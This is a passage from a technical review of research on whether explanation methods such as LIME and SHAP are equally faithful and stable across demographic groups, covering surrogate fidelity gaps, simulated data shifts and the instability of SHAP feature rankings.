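The small gaps are less reliable than the large ones. Balagopalan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and tested whether the gaps were greater than zero. If they applied the test to the gaps as they define them, it was easy to pass, because an absolute difference is never negative and five positive values out of five are enough for $p\approx0.03$. On three of the datasets, the logistic regressions had the same accuracy in every run, which suggests that the runs reused one split of the records. If so, the reported spread leaves out the uncertainty from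 sampling different people. The reoffending test set has only about 615 people, so one percentage point is about six people.

### Why SHAP had no gap until the explanation was shortened

SHAP's fidelity was perfect for every group, so the gaps between groups were zero. This is because SHAP's scores for a case, added to the model's average output, always equal the model's output for that case. *Explainability in action*, a study of healthcare models, also reports a fidelity of 1.000 for SHAP on four datasets and treats it as an expected property of the method, not as evidence that SHAP is better than LIME.

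People rarely read all 49 scores, however, and a shortened list no longer sums to the difference between the patient's output and the average. Suppose the average output is 0.3, a patient's output is 0.7, and the five largest scores sum to 0.15. The shortened explanation then implies an output of 0.45, which falls below a 0.5 cut-off even though the actual output is above it. If the omitted scores matter more in one group, that group's fidelity falls further. When Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the number of features in explanations of the intensive-care neural network, fidelity gaps between groups appeared for SHAP and widened for LIME.

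Scores can be unstable even when the fidelity gap is zero. The late-payments score was +2 in one explanation and −4 in another, although both had perfect fidelity.

### How a surrogate can hide or exaggerate a disparity

An auditor who cannot study the model directly might look for bias in its surrogate. This works only if the surrogate has the same demographic parity gap as the model, a property that *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) calls fairness preservation. Balagopalan and colleagues proved exactly how far the two gaps can differ.

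Write the surrogate's output as the model's output plus a residual, $E(x_i)=B(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$. Averaging within each of two groups and subtracting gives

$$DP_E=DP_B+\bigl(\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0\bigr),$$

where $DP_E$ and $DP_B$ are the surrogate's and the model's demographic parity gaps and $\bar\varepsilon_g$ is the mean residual in group $g$. The surrogate's gap therefore differs from the model's by the difference in mean residuals. The proof needs only the fact that averages add, so the result holds for good and bad surrogates alike.

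Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 20 points. If the mean residual (the surrogate's output minus the model's) is −2 points for men and +8 for women, the surrogate approves 48% of men and 38% of women. Its gap is 10 points, so an auditor who relied on it would underestimate the disparity by half.

Accuracy does not measure the direction of a surrogate's errors. In this example, the surrogate might wrongly approve 8% of women, wrongly approve 3% of men and wrongly refuse 5% of men. It would then match the model's decision for 92% of each group, so the accuracy gap would be zero even though the surrogate shows only half of the disparity in the model's decisions.

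In the income data, by contrast, LIME's accuracy for the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its mean residual differed by only 0.8. Small errors in a score can flip many decisions near the cut-off and still leave the group averages almost unchanged. Auditors should therefore compare mean residuals to check whether a surrogate preserves the demographic parity gap, and accuracy to assess the quality of individual explanations.

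Across all the data, mean residuals differed between groups by at most 4.9 points, which is small compared with the black-box models' demographic parity gaps of 14 to 26 points on the income, bar and reoffending data. The difference matters more when the true gap is small. The logistic regression for intensive care had a gap of 1.4 points, while the decision tree's mean residuals differed by 1.9 points. An error of that size could more than double the apparent gap or reverse its direction.

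### A simulation of the effect on decisions

To estimate the harm from fidelity gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether a student will pass the bar, along with an explanation. When the model is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the model is wrong, the officer decides correctly 65% of the time with a good explanation and 68% with a poor one, since the officer may notice the error when the explanation is poor. The researchers set average fidelity at 85% and let the groups' fidelity differ from it by up to 15 points.

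Larger fidelity gaps produced larger differences between men and women in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. The researchers estimated that more than 200 of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year could receive a wrong decision as a result.

The direction of this effect follows from the assumptions. The figures for good explanations come from a user study of beer reviews, and the researchers chose the figures for poor ones. The assumptions also keep the effect small, because a poor explanation changes the officer's accuracy by at most about three points. Even a 30-point difference in fidelity between the sexes therefore changes the difference in decision accuracy by less than one point. Balagopalan and colleagues say studies with real users are needed to confirm the result.

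### Other definitions of explanation quality

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) did a similar study at the same time, *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, and reached a less favourable result for SHAP. They applied six explanation methods to logistic regressions and neural networks trained on credit, school-performance and reoffending data, and compared groups on five measures, some of which concern the scores themselves rather than fidelity.

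| Measure | What it records | Significant group differences |
|---|---|---:|
| Ground-truth fidelity | Share of the explanation's top five features that are also among the top five coefficients of a logistic regression | 2 of 18 |
| Prediction-gap fidelity | Change in the prediction when small random noise alters every feature outside the top five | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the scores when small random noise alters the case | 5 of 36 |
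| Consistency | Change in the scores when the method runs again on the same case | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features that score above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

Explanation accuracy differed significantly between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%), while chance alone would produce about eight at the 5% level. SHAP had significant differences in 29.6% of its comparisons and LIME in 11.1%. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case, had the highest rate at 33.3%.

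SHAP could have no fidelity gap in one study and many in the other because the studies define fidelity differently. Balagopalan and colleagues check whether the scores add up to the model's output, which SHAP guarantees. Dai and colleagues check whether the highest-ranked features are the ones that matter, and SHAP offers no such guarantee.

Their ground-truth measure is also a questionable test of SHAP, because SHAP correctly gives a feature with a large coefficient a score near zero for anyone close to the population average on that feature. Both significant results on this measure came from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which also accounts for distance from a baseline. The results may simply reflect differences in these distances between the two groups.

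A difference in prediction-gap fidelity between groups can come from the model as well as from the explanation method. If the model's output changes more steeply around women's records than around men's, the same noise will change women's predictions more, even if the method ranks the features correctly for both. Dai and colleagues treat any difference in fidelity as a fault of the explanation method, though they accept that a difference in stability or sparsity may come from the model.

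Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, use "fidelity" for the accuracy a model loses when its highest-scoring feature is masked, and treat a difference in explanation quality between groups as bias in the model. This inference fails if predictions for one group rely on many features and predictions for another rely on one, because masking a single feature will then affect the groups differently even if every explanation is accurate.

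### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies extend this work to text and images, but they use other measures, so they do not directly replicate the fidelity gaps. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six explanation methods on five language models. They measured faithfulness (how well the scores reflect what the model relies on), robustness and complexity. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts, and 54.8% also had an effect size of at least 0.2, which is small by convention.

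Many of the runs used pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and asked the model to identify the gender. When Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on these balanced pairs, more than 80% of runs still showed a significant difference in faithfulness. They conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparity. But a model trained on balanced data may still treat the genders differently. For example, it might learn to detect "she" and classify everything else as male. The direction of the difference was also often the same for all explanation methods, which Dhaini and colleagues take as a sign that the model determines the direction.

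*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) reports little difference in explanations between groups in a study of retinal screening for diabetic eye disease. A score for the consistency of the image regions the explanations highlighted varied by only 0.03 across groups, while the models' sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they detected, varied by 23%. But the researchers calculated the consistency score from correctly classified images, so it leaves out the missed cases that make sensitivity unequal.

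Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, because the groups would have been too small. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, propose a measure of explanation stability for such groups. It pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall average, which reduces noise but can shrink a real difference. If the smoothing constant in their formula is 20, a group of 20 people keeps only half its difference from the average.

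### The search for a cause

Balagopalan and colleagues suspected a link between unfair black-box models and large fidelity gaps because they found both on the income and bar data. Their reoffending results do not fit this pattern. The reoffending models had demographic parity gaps of about 22 points, larger than on the income data, but LIME's accuracy gap between groups never exceeded 2.4 points.

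Two neural networks were retrained to be fairer, to test whether their explanations would become fairer too. The demographic parity gap fell from 14 to 9 points on the bar data and from 2 to 0.6 on the intensive-care data. Most fidelity gaps also fell. For the decision-tree explanation on the bar data, the accuracy gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points but the AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0, so whether the explanations became fairer depends on the measure.

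The researchers then tested whether the gaps come from features that reveal a person's group. On the intensive-care data, they kept only ten features that carried almost no information about sex. Accuracy gaps for the whole-dataset surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, although AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 remained for decision trees. This is weak evidence that group information causes the gaps, because removing features also changed the model. With ten features, the model predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a surrogate that predicted survival for everyone would agree with it about 97% of the time. On the bar data, the same procedure left a model that gave everyone the same prediction, so the fidelity gap was zero but meaningless.

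Unequal group sizes do not fully explain the gaps. When the researchers trained the black-box models on equal numbers from each group, LIME's accuracy gap for the income neural network fell only from 20.6 to 19.1 points, and the decision tree's maximum gap for the bar neural network grew from 11.5 to 17.4 points.

Changing how the surrogates were trained had mixed results. For LIME, the researchers used Just Train Twice, which fits a model, then fits it again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. This method doesn't require group labels, which suits LIME because its altered copies don't belong to real people. It reduced the AUROC gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Balancing the groups when training decision trees did not help on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for the intensive-care logistic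 regression.

A gap could also arise if a group's records lie where the model is hard to approximate. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate for a neural network trained on California housing data had a fidelity of about 0.65 on ordinary and high-income records but only 0.289 on the lowest-income ones, where the network was highly nonlinear. A group concentrated among the lowest-income records would have less accurate explanations even if neither the model nor the surrogate used group membership.

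Explanation accuracy can also differ between groups because certain feature values cause errors and are more common in one group. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports this for language models that turned SHAP scores into written explanations. Some models misread values that sound unfavourable but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. The errors were more frequent in groups where these values were more common. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, handled these values correctly and showed no such group differences.

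Fixed datasets cannot show which of these mechanisms produced a gap, because many properties vary together. LIME's largest gap from the average was on the bar data, which also have five groups instead of two and a 95% pass rate. Either property could have contributed, as could the shape of the model or differences in the features. Mhasawade and colleagues criticise earlier studies for focusing on the outputs of explanation methods, and use simulations to vary the possible causes one at a time.

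## Simulations that alter the data-generating process

Mhasawade and colleagues used simulated data to look for the causes of LIME's fidelity gaps. They made four changes in turn: reducing the disadvantaged group's share of the training data, removing part of that group's range, giving the two groups different relations between inputs and outcome, and withholding a relevant variable from the model.

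The largest gap between groups was about 27.6 percentage points when the relations differed (concept shift), 4.5 when the range was missing (covariate shift), and 1.6 when the share was reduced or the variable was withheld. On real income data, several of these patterns weakened or reversed.

### The simulated population

Each simulated person has a protected attribute $A$ (0 for the disadvantaged group, 1 for the advantaged group), two other characteristics $L$ and $C$, and an outcome $Y$ that the model has to predict. In a lending example, $A$ could be sex, $L$ income, $C$ the local cost of living and $Y$ default. Women earn less, people in expensive areas earn more, and default depends on income and living costs but not directly on sex. The equations are

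$$A\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5),\qquad C\sim N(0,1),\qquad L=0.7A+0.3C+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,0.5),$$

$$i=0.5C-1.5L+0.5,\qquad P(Y=1)=\begin{cases}0.9 & \text{if } i\ge 0\\ 0.1 & \text{if } i<0.\end{cases}$$

The index $i$ combines $L$ and $C$, and the chance of default jumps from 10% to 90% when it reaches zero. (The paper prints the upper condition here as $i\ge1$, which leaves values between 0 and 1 undefined, but it uses $i\ge0$ in its equation for concept shift.)

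The index averages 0.5 in the disadvantaged group and −0.55 in the advantaged group, so the group averages are almost equally far from the cut-off, on opposite sides. Surrogates make most of their mistakes near a cut-off, where a small error in the score changes the decision. A model that learns this process correctly should therefore have almost no fidelity gap.

Mhasawade and colleagues generated 20,000 records and trained a logistic regression and a four-layer neural network on 70% of them, each with and without $A$ as an input. They explained the test cases with LIME, using 1,000 altered copies per case, but did not divide numerical features into bands as LIME does by default. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The gaps below are mean accuracy gaps between groups, in percentage points.

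| Change to the data | Logistic regression without $A$ | Logistic regression with $A$ | Neural network without $A$ | Neural network with $A$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disadvantaged group is 5% of training data | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Training data cover 20% of the group's range | 0.05 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 4.46 |
| Moderate concept shift | 0.09 | 0.17 | 3.70 | 1.47 |
| High concept shift | 0.04 | 0.55 | 27.63 | 5.92 |

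The smallest gaps in the table are indistinguishable from noise. The test set has about 3,000 people per group, and if the surrogate matched the model for 99% of each group, their measured match rates would typically differ by about 0.2 points by chance. In a setting shared by two of the experiments, with equal group sizes and no missing range, the logistic regression without $A$ had a gap of 0.21 in one experiment and 0.08 in the other.

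### A smaller share of the training data

The first experiment varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. For models without $A$, the gap stayed at about 0.2 points. In the data-generating process, the outcome does not depend on $A$ given $L$ and $C$, so a model can learn the rule for women from the records of men. Even at a 5% share, the training data also included several hundred women, which is plenty for learning a rule with two inputs.

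Fidelity gaps appeared when the model received $A$ as an input. The correct weight for $A$ is zero, but a model trained on few women may learn a chance association between sex and default. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that such spurious correlations widen the fidelity gap. Spurious correlations alone don't explain this, because a surrogate can imitate a wrong model as faithfully as a right one. The spurious weight may move women's scores closer to the cut-off, or LIME may generate too few altered copies resembling women, since it draws them from the statistics of the training data.

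In the paper's table and detailed results, the logistic regression had the 1.6-point gap, but the summary lists the neural network as having the largest gap. The detailed results also state that the neural network's gap "dropped" from 0.52 to 1.1 points as the shares became equal. The gap was 0.18 points in the same setting of the covariate-shift experiment, so 1.1 may be a misprint for 0.11. Either way, the group's share had a small effect, and only on models that used $A$.

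In these simulations, data imbalance alone had almost no effect when both groups followed the same rule and the model did not use group membership. This complicates a common account of why explanations are unfair. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) trace a causal chain from data imbalance to unequal chances of changing a decision.

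### A missing part of the range

To simulate covariate shift, the researchers removed disadvantaged-group records with values of $L$ below a threshold. They raised the threshold until the remaining training records covered only 20% of the range of $L$ in the test data. The resulting data resemble a lender's past records that include women only if they had high incomes. The relation between income and default stays the same, but the model is used to score low-income women even though its training data include none.

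The neural network with $A$ had a gap of 4.46 points at 20% overlap and 0.18 at full overlap. Without $A$, the gap at 20% overlap was 0.84. A network without $A$ can learn about low incomes from men and apply the same rule to women, whereas a network with $A$ can learn a separate rule for women that the data don't constrain at low incomes. Much of the gap had disappeared by about 60% overlap.

A model's poor accuracy outside the training range lowers a surrogate's fidelity only if the model is also hard to imitate there. In the California housing experiment in *Faithful to What?*, the highest and lowest incomes were both outside the training range, but the surrogate's fidelity collapsed only at the lowest incomes.

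Removing records also changed the explainer, because LIME's altered copies depend on the mean and spread of the training data. Without low-income women, the copies shift towards higher incomes, so the surrogate may fit badly at low incomes even if the model behaves simply there. The small gaps for models without $A$ suggest that this effect was minor, but the design cannot rule it out. Separating the two effects would require training the model on the reduced data while giving LIME the full data, and then doing the reverse.

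### Different relations in the two groups

Concept shift produced by far the largest gap. Here the researchers reduced the random variation in $L$ to $N(0,0.1)$ and used a new index:

$$i=0.5C-L+1.5AL+\beta(1-A)L-0.2 .$$

$\beta$ affects only the disadvantaged group. The terms in $L$ add up to a coefficient of 0.5 for the advantaged group and $\beta-1$ for the disadvantaged group.

| Setting in the paper | $\beta$ | Coefficient of $L$, advantaged group | Coefficient of $L$, disadvantaged group |
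|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| High | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In the "low" setting, both groups follow the same rule, so there is no concept shift. In the other two settings, a higher $L$ makes the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other.

Leaving out the protected attribute $A$ made the neural network's explanations far more unequal. Between the moderate and high settings, the gap rose from 3.70 to 27.63 points without $A$ and from 1.47 to 5.92 points with it. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that omitting $A$ hides its importance in the model's predictions.

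The equations suggest a more specific mechanism. A network without $A$ can infer a person's group from $L-0.3C$, which averages 0 in the disadvantaged group and 0.7 in the advantaged group and varies little within each. The network can then apply a different rule to each group, switching when $L-0.3C$ is around 0.35. LIME fits one straight line to the copies, and if they lie on both sides of the switch, that line can't describe either rule well. A network that receives $A$ can use it to switch rules and doesn't have to rely on $L$ and $C$ to do so.

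The high setting also puts the disadvantaged group very close to the cut-off. For this group, an increase of 1 in $C$ raises the index by 0.5 directly and lowers it by 0.45 through $L$. The two effects nearly cancel, so the index stays near −0.2 for almost any value of $C$. Small errors in the surrogate can therefore flip many decisions. In the moderate setting, the same increase in $C$ raises the index by 0.35, so the group's index values are much more spread out.

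Moving from moderate to high therefore changes both the strength of the concept shift and the group's distance from the cut-off. The jump to 27.63 points shows that concept shift can produce a very large gap, but not how quickly the gap grows as the shift increases. A better test would vary $\beta$ in small steps and adjust the constant to keep the two groups equally far from the cut-off.

### A missing cause

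In the last experiment, the researchers withheld $C$ from the model and varied its direct effect $\alpha$ on the outcome from 0 to 1.5. They reduced the effect of $A$ on $L$ from 0.7 to 0.3 and used the index

$$i=\alpha C+L-0.2 .$$

The paper gives this expression as the probability of the outcome, but its value can fall below 0 or exceed 1, so the researchers presumably applied the same 10%/90% rule as before.

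With $\alpha=0.5$, the neural network's gap was 0.13 points when the network received $C$ and 0.27 when it did not. With $\alpha=1.5$, the gap was 0.09 with $C$ and 1.55 without it. The logistic regression's gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.07 with or without $C$.

The researchers' explanation is that leaving out a variable may mask its importance in the predictions. But fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the model, and here neither uses $C$, so leaving it out can widen the gap only by changing what the network learns from the remaining inputs. Without $C$, the inputs no longer explain why people with the same $L$ have different outcomes, and a flexible network may fit an irregular curve to these chance differences. A linear surrogate would struggle to follow such a curve, whereas a logistic regression cannot learn one.

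### Why linear models often had smaller gaps

A logistic regression has a linear decision boundary, and LIME's surrogate is also linear, so the surrogate can usually reproduce the boundary for both groups. The match is imperfect because the surrogate fits a straight line to probabilities that follow an S-shaped curve. This may be why the logistic regression with $A$ still had a gap of 2.2 points under covariate shift.

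Balagopalan and colleagues give a related explanation in an appendix. A surrogate should imitate a model well if the model's predictions are stable when its inputs change slightly, but gaps can appear, especially in accuracy, if the predictions fluctuate. The team varied the spread of LIME's altered copies from 0.001 to 20 and found small gaps at both extremes and larger ones in between. The size of a gap therefore depends on a setting of the explainer as well as on the model and data.

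A model can have a small fidelity gap and still be less accurate for one group than for the other. Under high concept shift, the logistic regression without $A$ had the smallest fidelity gap in the experiment, at 0.04 points. Its explanations were almost equally faithful for both groups, but the model itself was wrong about at least one of them, because it has only one coefficient for $L$ and the true coefficients have opposite signs in the two groups. As concept shift increased, the difference in accuracy between the groups grew for every model, including this one.

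### The test on income data

Mhasawade and colleagues then looked for the same effects in the Adult dataset, the income data that Balagopalan and colleagues also used. The protected attribute was sex, weekly working hours served as $L$, and nationality was the omitted variable. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted income less accurately for men (about 78%) than for women (91%).

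They could control the share of men in the training data and remove men who worked long hours. They could not control concept shift, since the relation between hours and income is fixed in the records. They found that this relation differed between men and women at a significance level of 0.1, and trained models on equal numbers of men and women. The table gives the mean gaps, in percentage points, for this experiment and for the omission of nationality.

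| Black-box model | Sex included | Sex left out | Nationality included | Nationality left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 6.3 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Neural network | 7.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

The mean gaps in the table are about three times as large as the figures in the paper's text for the same results, such as 6.3 points compared with 2.1, because the text labels the maximum gap from the average as the mean gap. The ratio again shows that explanations are less accurate for men.

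On the Adult data, leaving out sex reduced the neural network's gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, whereas leaving out $A$ under high concept shift in the simulation had increased it from 5.92 to 27.63. Leaving out nationality also reduced the gap, from 8.3 to 7.0, whereas leaving out $C$ in the simulation had increased it. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the Adult results on concept shift and omitted variables as "consistent" with the simulations. The logistic regression results do match in one respect, since the gap was smaller without the protected attribute in both the Adult data and the simulation.

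Restricting men's working hours also had mixed effects. As overlap rose from 20% to 100%, the neural network's gap fell from 4.61 to 2.94 points without sex as an input, but rose from 0.50 to 2.93 with it. These figures from the paper's text again seem to be maximum gaps, judging by the scale of its plots. In the simulation, by contrast, the models with $A$ improved most with more overlap.

Increasing the share of men from 5% to 50% had a clearer effect on the logistic regressions than in the simulation. The gap fell from 3.77 to 1.40 points in one regression and from 2.11 to 1.13 in the other. It fell by only 0.03 points for the neural network with sex as an input and by 0.91 points for the one without it.

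Mhasawade and colleagues give three reasons for the differences. First, income in the Adult data depends on sex even after accounting for the other variables, so including sex fits the causal structure, unlike in the simulations of sample share and covariate shift. Second, income depends nonlinearly on the inputs, so a logistic regression fits it poorly and gains more from extra records of men. Third, the two simulated groups were about equally easy to predict, with accuracy differences of 0.10 to 0.18 points, compared with about 13 points in the Adult data.

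These reasons are plausible, but the experiment does not test them. The simulations could have included a nonlinear relation, or one group that was harder to predict, to check whether the Adult pattern appeared. The difference in predictability seems especially important. If a model predicts a low income for nearly all women, those predictions are far from the cut-off, and a surrogate can match them easily. Men's predictions fall on both sides of the cut-off, so the surrogate has more chances to be wrong. A gap could then exist before any change to the sample, and each change could widen or narrow it depending on which way it moved men's predictions.

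Other factors can change the size of a gap more than leaving out sex or nationality does. On the same dataset and with the same measure, Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of 20.6 points for their neural network, compared with 7 to 8 points here. The two studies used different networks and LIME settings.

### How far the results extend

The simulations show that properties of the data can cause fidelity gaps, because the researchers changed those properties deliberately and the gaps followed. Observational data cannot provide this evidence so easily, and Popoola and Sheppard argue that it cannot be used to identify whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions. But the simulations only show what happens in the processes the researchers wrote, and the sizes of the four effects depend on the coefficients they chose. The results do not mean that concept shift is generally six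 times as harmful as covariate shift, even though 27.6 is about six times 4.5, because the two experiments have no common scale for comparing a "high" concept shift with an overlap of 20%.

The process is also simple, with two ordinary inputs and no hidden factor that affects both the protected attribute and the outcome. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes causal graphs for other cases, including hidden causes that are distributed differently across groups and outcomes that produce the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Fidelity gaps may behave differently in those cases. Five seeds are few for comparing gaps of a fraction of a point, but the jump under high concept shift is far too large to be noise.

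The researchers measured fidelity in all these experiments and did not report whether the feature scores changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that the fit of LIME's surrogate stayed almost constant across conditions in which LIME's feature scores changed. A fidelity gap of zero in the simulations therefore does not mean that the explanations stayed the same when the data changed.

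Mhasawade and colleagues recommend extending the work to SHAP. SHAP's fidelity gap would be zero in every condition, so an extension would have to measure something else, such as whether the model relies most on the highest-ranked features, or how much the scores shift when the data-generating process changes.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the four manipulations with SHAP or another explanation method. The closest is the study of language models by Dhaini and colleagues, which tested SHAP, LIME and four other methods on datasets in which gender mattered to different degrees. On two measures of faithfulness that partly mask words instead of removing them, more than 95% of runs showed a significant difference between male and female texts when the models predicted gender. The figure was below 40% when they predicted reoffending and below 20% when they detected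 stereotypes. This fits the idea that gaps grow with the influence of the protected attribute, but the datasets also differ in their texts, sizes and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate that influence as a simulation could.

Other recent work changes either the data or the training, but measures different outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) introduces a group absent from the training data and tests whether a detector can recognise the change from the distribution of SHAP or LIME scores. Different types of model responded differently to the same shift, as in Mhasawade and colleagues' simulations. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) changes how a language model is trained and compares its SHAP explanations with the reasons people gave. The new training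 narrowed the differences between demographic groups but moderately reduced predictive performance, which suggests that both the training method and the data can affect these differences.

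## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the data given to the explainer

Suppose a bank explains a loan refusal with SHAP, using 100 past applicants as the reference sample. If it draws another 100 from the same files, the scores will differ slightly. This sampling noise shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. If the bank instead switches from all past applicants to accepted ones, the scores measure a different quantity. A larger sample will estimate that quantity more precisely, but it will not remove the difference between the two sets of scores.

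Experiments with a fixed model can separate these two effects. Most of the results concern the scores alone, since SHAP's fidelity stays perfect throughout.

### Early measurements of sampling noise

LIME draws a new set of altered copies on every run, so its scores vary too. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices to measure this variation. The first is the average share of features that two runs have in common. The second is how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap across runs.

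Visani and colleagues trained a model on about 39,000 loan records from Italian lenders and used LIME ten times to explain its prediction for one good payer. With well-chosen settings, the runs agreed, and the main reasons were the applicant's credit bureau score and a year without unpaid instalments. With a bad choice of neighbourhood width and regression penalty, the runs gave different explanations, which a user who ran LIME only once would not have noticed. The coefficient index can be high even when the coefficients are noisy, because their wide intervals overlap easily. Visani and colleagues warn that runs can agree even when the surrogate imitates the model badly.

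*An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of the same problem in SHAP. The researchers trained a small neural network on 70% of 44,918 intensive-care admissions, using 21 measurements, such as age and heart rate, to predict deaths. They then explained its predictions for the other 30%. They drew 100 reference samples of each size they tested, from 100 to 1,000 records, and recalculated the scores for each sample.

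Averaging over ten times as many records should cut the variance to about a tenth, and for most measurements it fell at least that far. When the number of records rose from 100 to 1,000, the variance of the scores for age, summed over patients, fell from 153 to 11. The variance for heart rate fell less, from 26.7 to 5.2.

The ranking of the measurements stabilized more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked them by total absolute score over all patients and split each ranking into quarters. The overlap in membership between matching quarters rose from 0.87 with 100 records to 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter measure, based on how many neighbouring pairs appear in the same order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Even 0.64 is low, because the formula takes a fourth root, so a quarter with only one matching pair out of four would score 0.71.

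The middle of the ranking was the least stable. With 1,000 records, the second quarter scored 0.48 on the stricter measure and the bottom quarter scored 0.82. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because a measurement can move out of a middle quarter in two directions but out of the top or bottom quarter in only one.

These rankings combine the scores of more than 13,000 patients, which smooths out some of the noise. The list a refused applicant receives is based on one person's scores, so it lacks this smoothing.

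### How often one person's reasons change

Hwang and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice, measured how often such individual lists change. They used four datasets: German Credit, Diabetes (onset of the disease), ACS Income (from a US census survey) and Give Me Some Credit (serious late payment). They tested five model types: a decision tree, two kinds of tree ensemble and two neural networks. One of the networks, the FT-Transformer, adapts the architecture used in language models to tables.

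The researchers gave SHAP 100 reference records, a common number in its tutorials, and explained the model's prediction for each person five times. They used separate random seeds to train the model and to choose the reference records, so they could vary either one and hold the other fixed. The five runs produced ten pairs of explanations per person, and the researchers compared each pair on three measures.

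The distance between two lists of scores, $\phi$ and $\phi'$, is the square root of the sum of squared differences, $\sqrt{\sum_m(\phi_m-\phi'_m)^2}$. It measures how much the scores differ, whether or not their order changed.

The top-three measure compares the sets $T$ and $T'$ of the three features with the largest absolute scores:

$$J=1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}.$$

It is 0 if the sets match, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.

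Rank-biased overlap compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. For $d$ features,

$$S=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d,\qquad p=1-\frac1d,$$

where $A_\ell$ is the share of features that the first $\ell$ places of the two rankings have in common. With ten features, swapping the top two lowers $S$ from 1 to 0.9, while swapping the bottom two lowers it by only about 0.005.

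Hwang and colleagues set a threshold for a large difference by simulating pairs of random explanations. For distance, they divided a total score of 0.4 among the features at random for each explanation, with most of it going to the top third. For rankings, they made two slightly shuffled copies of one common order. They repeated this with a range of settings and used the lowest resulting average as the threshold. The table shows the results for the FT-Transformer, with the model fixed and the reference records drawn at random.

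| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs whose top three changed beyond the threshold | Pairs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

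The share of pairs beyond the distance threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model, so an auditor who checked only distance would have concluded that the explanations were stable. But rank-biased overlap detected changes. On Give Me Some Credit, 23% to 42% of pairs exceeded its threshold for the decision tree and the two neural networks.

The thresholds explain part of this contrast. For Give Me Some Credit, the researchers' formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125. Explanations from random samples were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with the full training data, so they had little chance of exceeding it. The top-three threshold, by contrast, was easy to exceed because it lay below 0.5, the smallest possible change. The percentages therefore count how often at least one of the top three features changed. The 42.9% figure for the leading feature is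 stronger evidence because it does not depend on a threshold.

Small changes in scores can reorder a feature ranking when features are nearly tied. If income scores 0.021 and age 0.020, a change of 0.002 is enough to swap them. The measured distance between the two explanations is small, but the applicant now receives a different main reason.

### Why confident predictions were not safe

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were less stable for the confident predictions of several model types.

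This is less surprising given that SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and its average output. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in this dataset fell seriously behind on payments. If the model's average output is about 0.07, the ten features' scores for a confident prediction of 0.03 add up to −0.04. Many of the scores may be tiny and close together, so noise can easily reorder them. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that small gaps between scores cause the instability, but they did not test whether the rarity of late payment is responsible.

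Alice's case shows that reasons can also be unstable when the output is far from average. Her predicted risk was 0.94. Over five runs, the score for her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank varied from eleventh to second. No feature was among her top three in more than three of the five runs. But she is an extreme case. For the median applicant in German Credit, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

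### What reduces the noise

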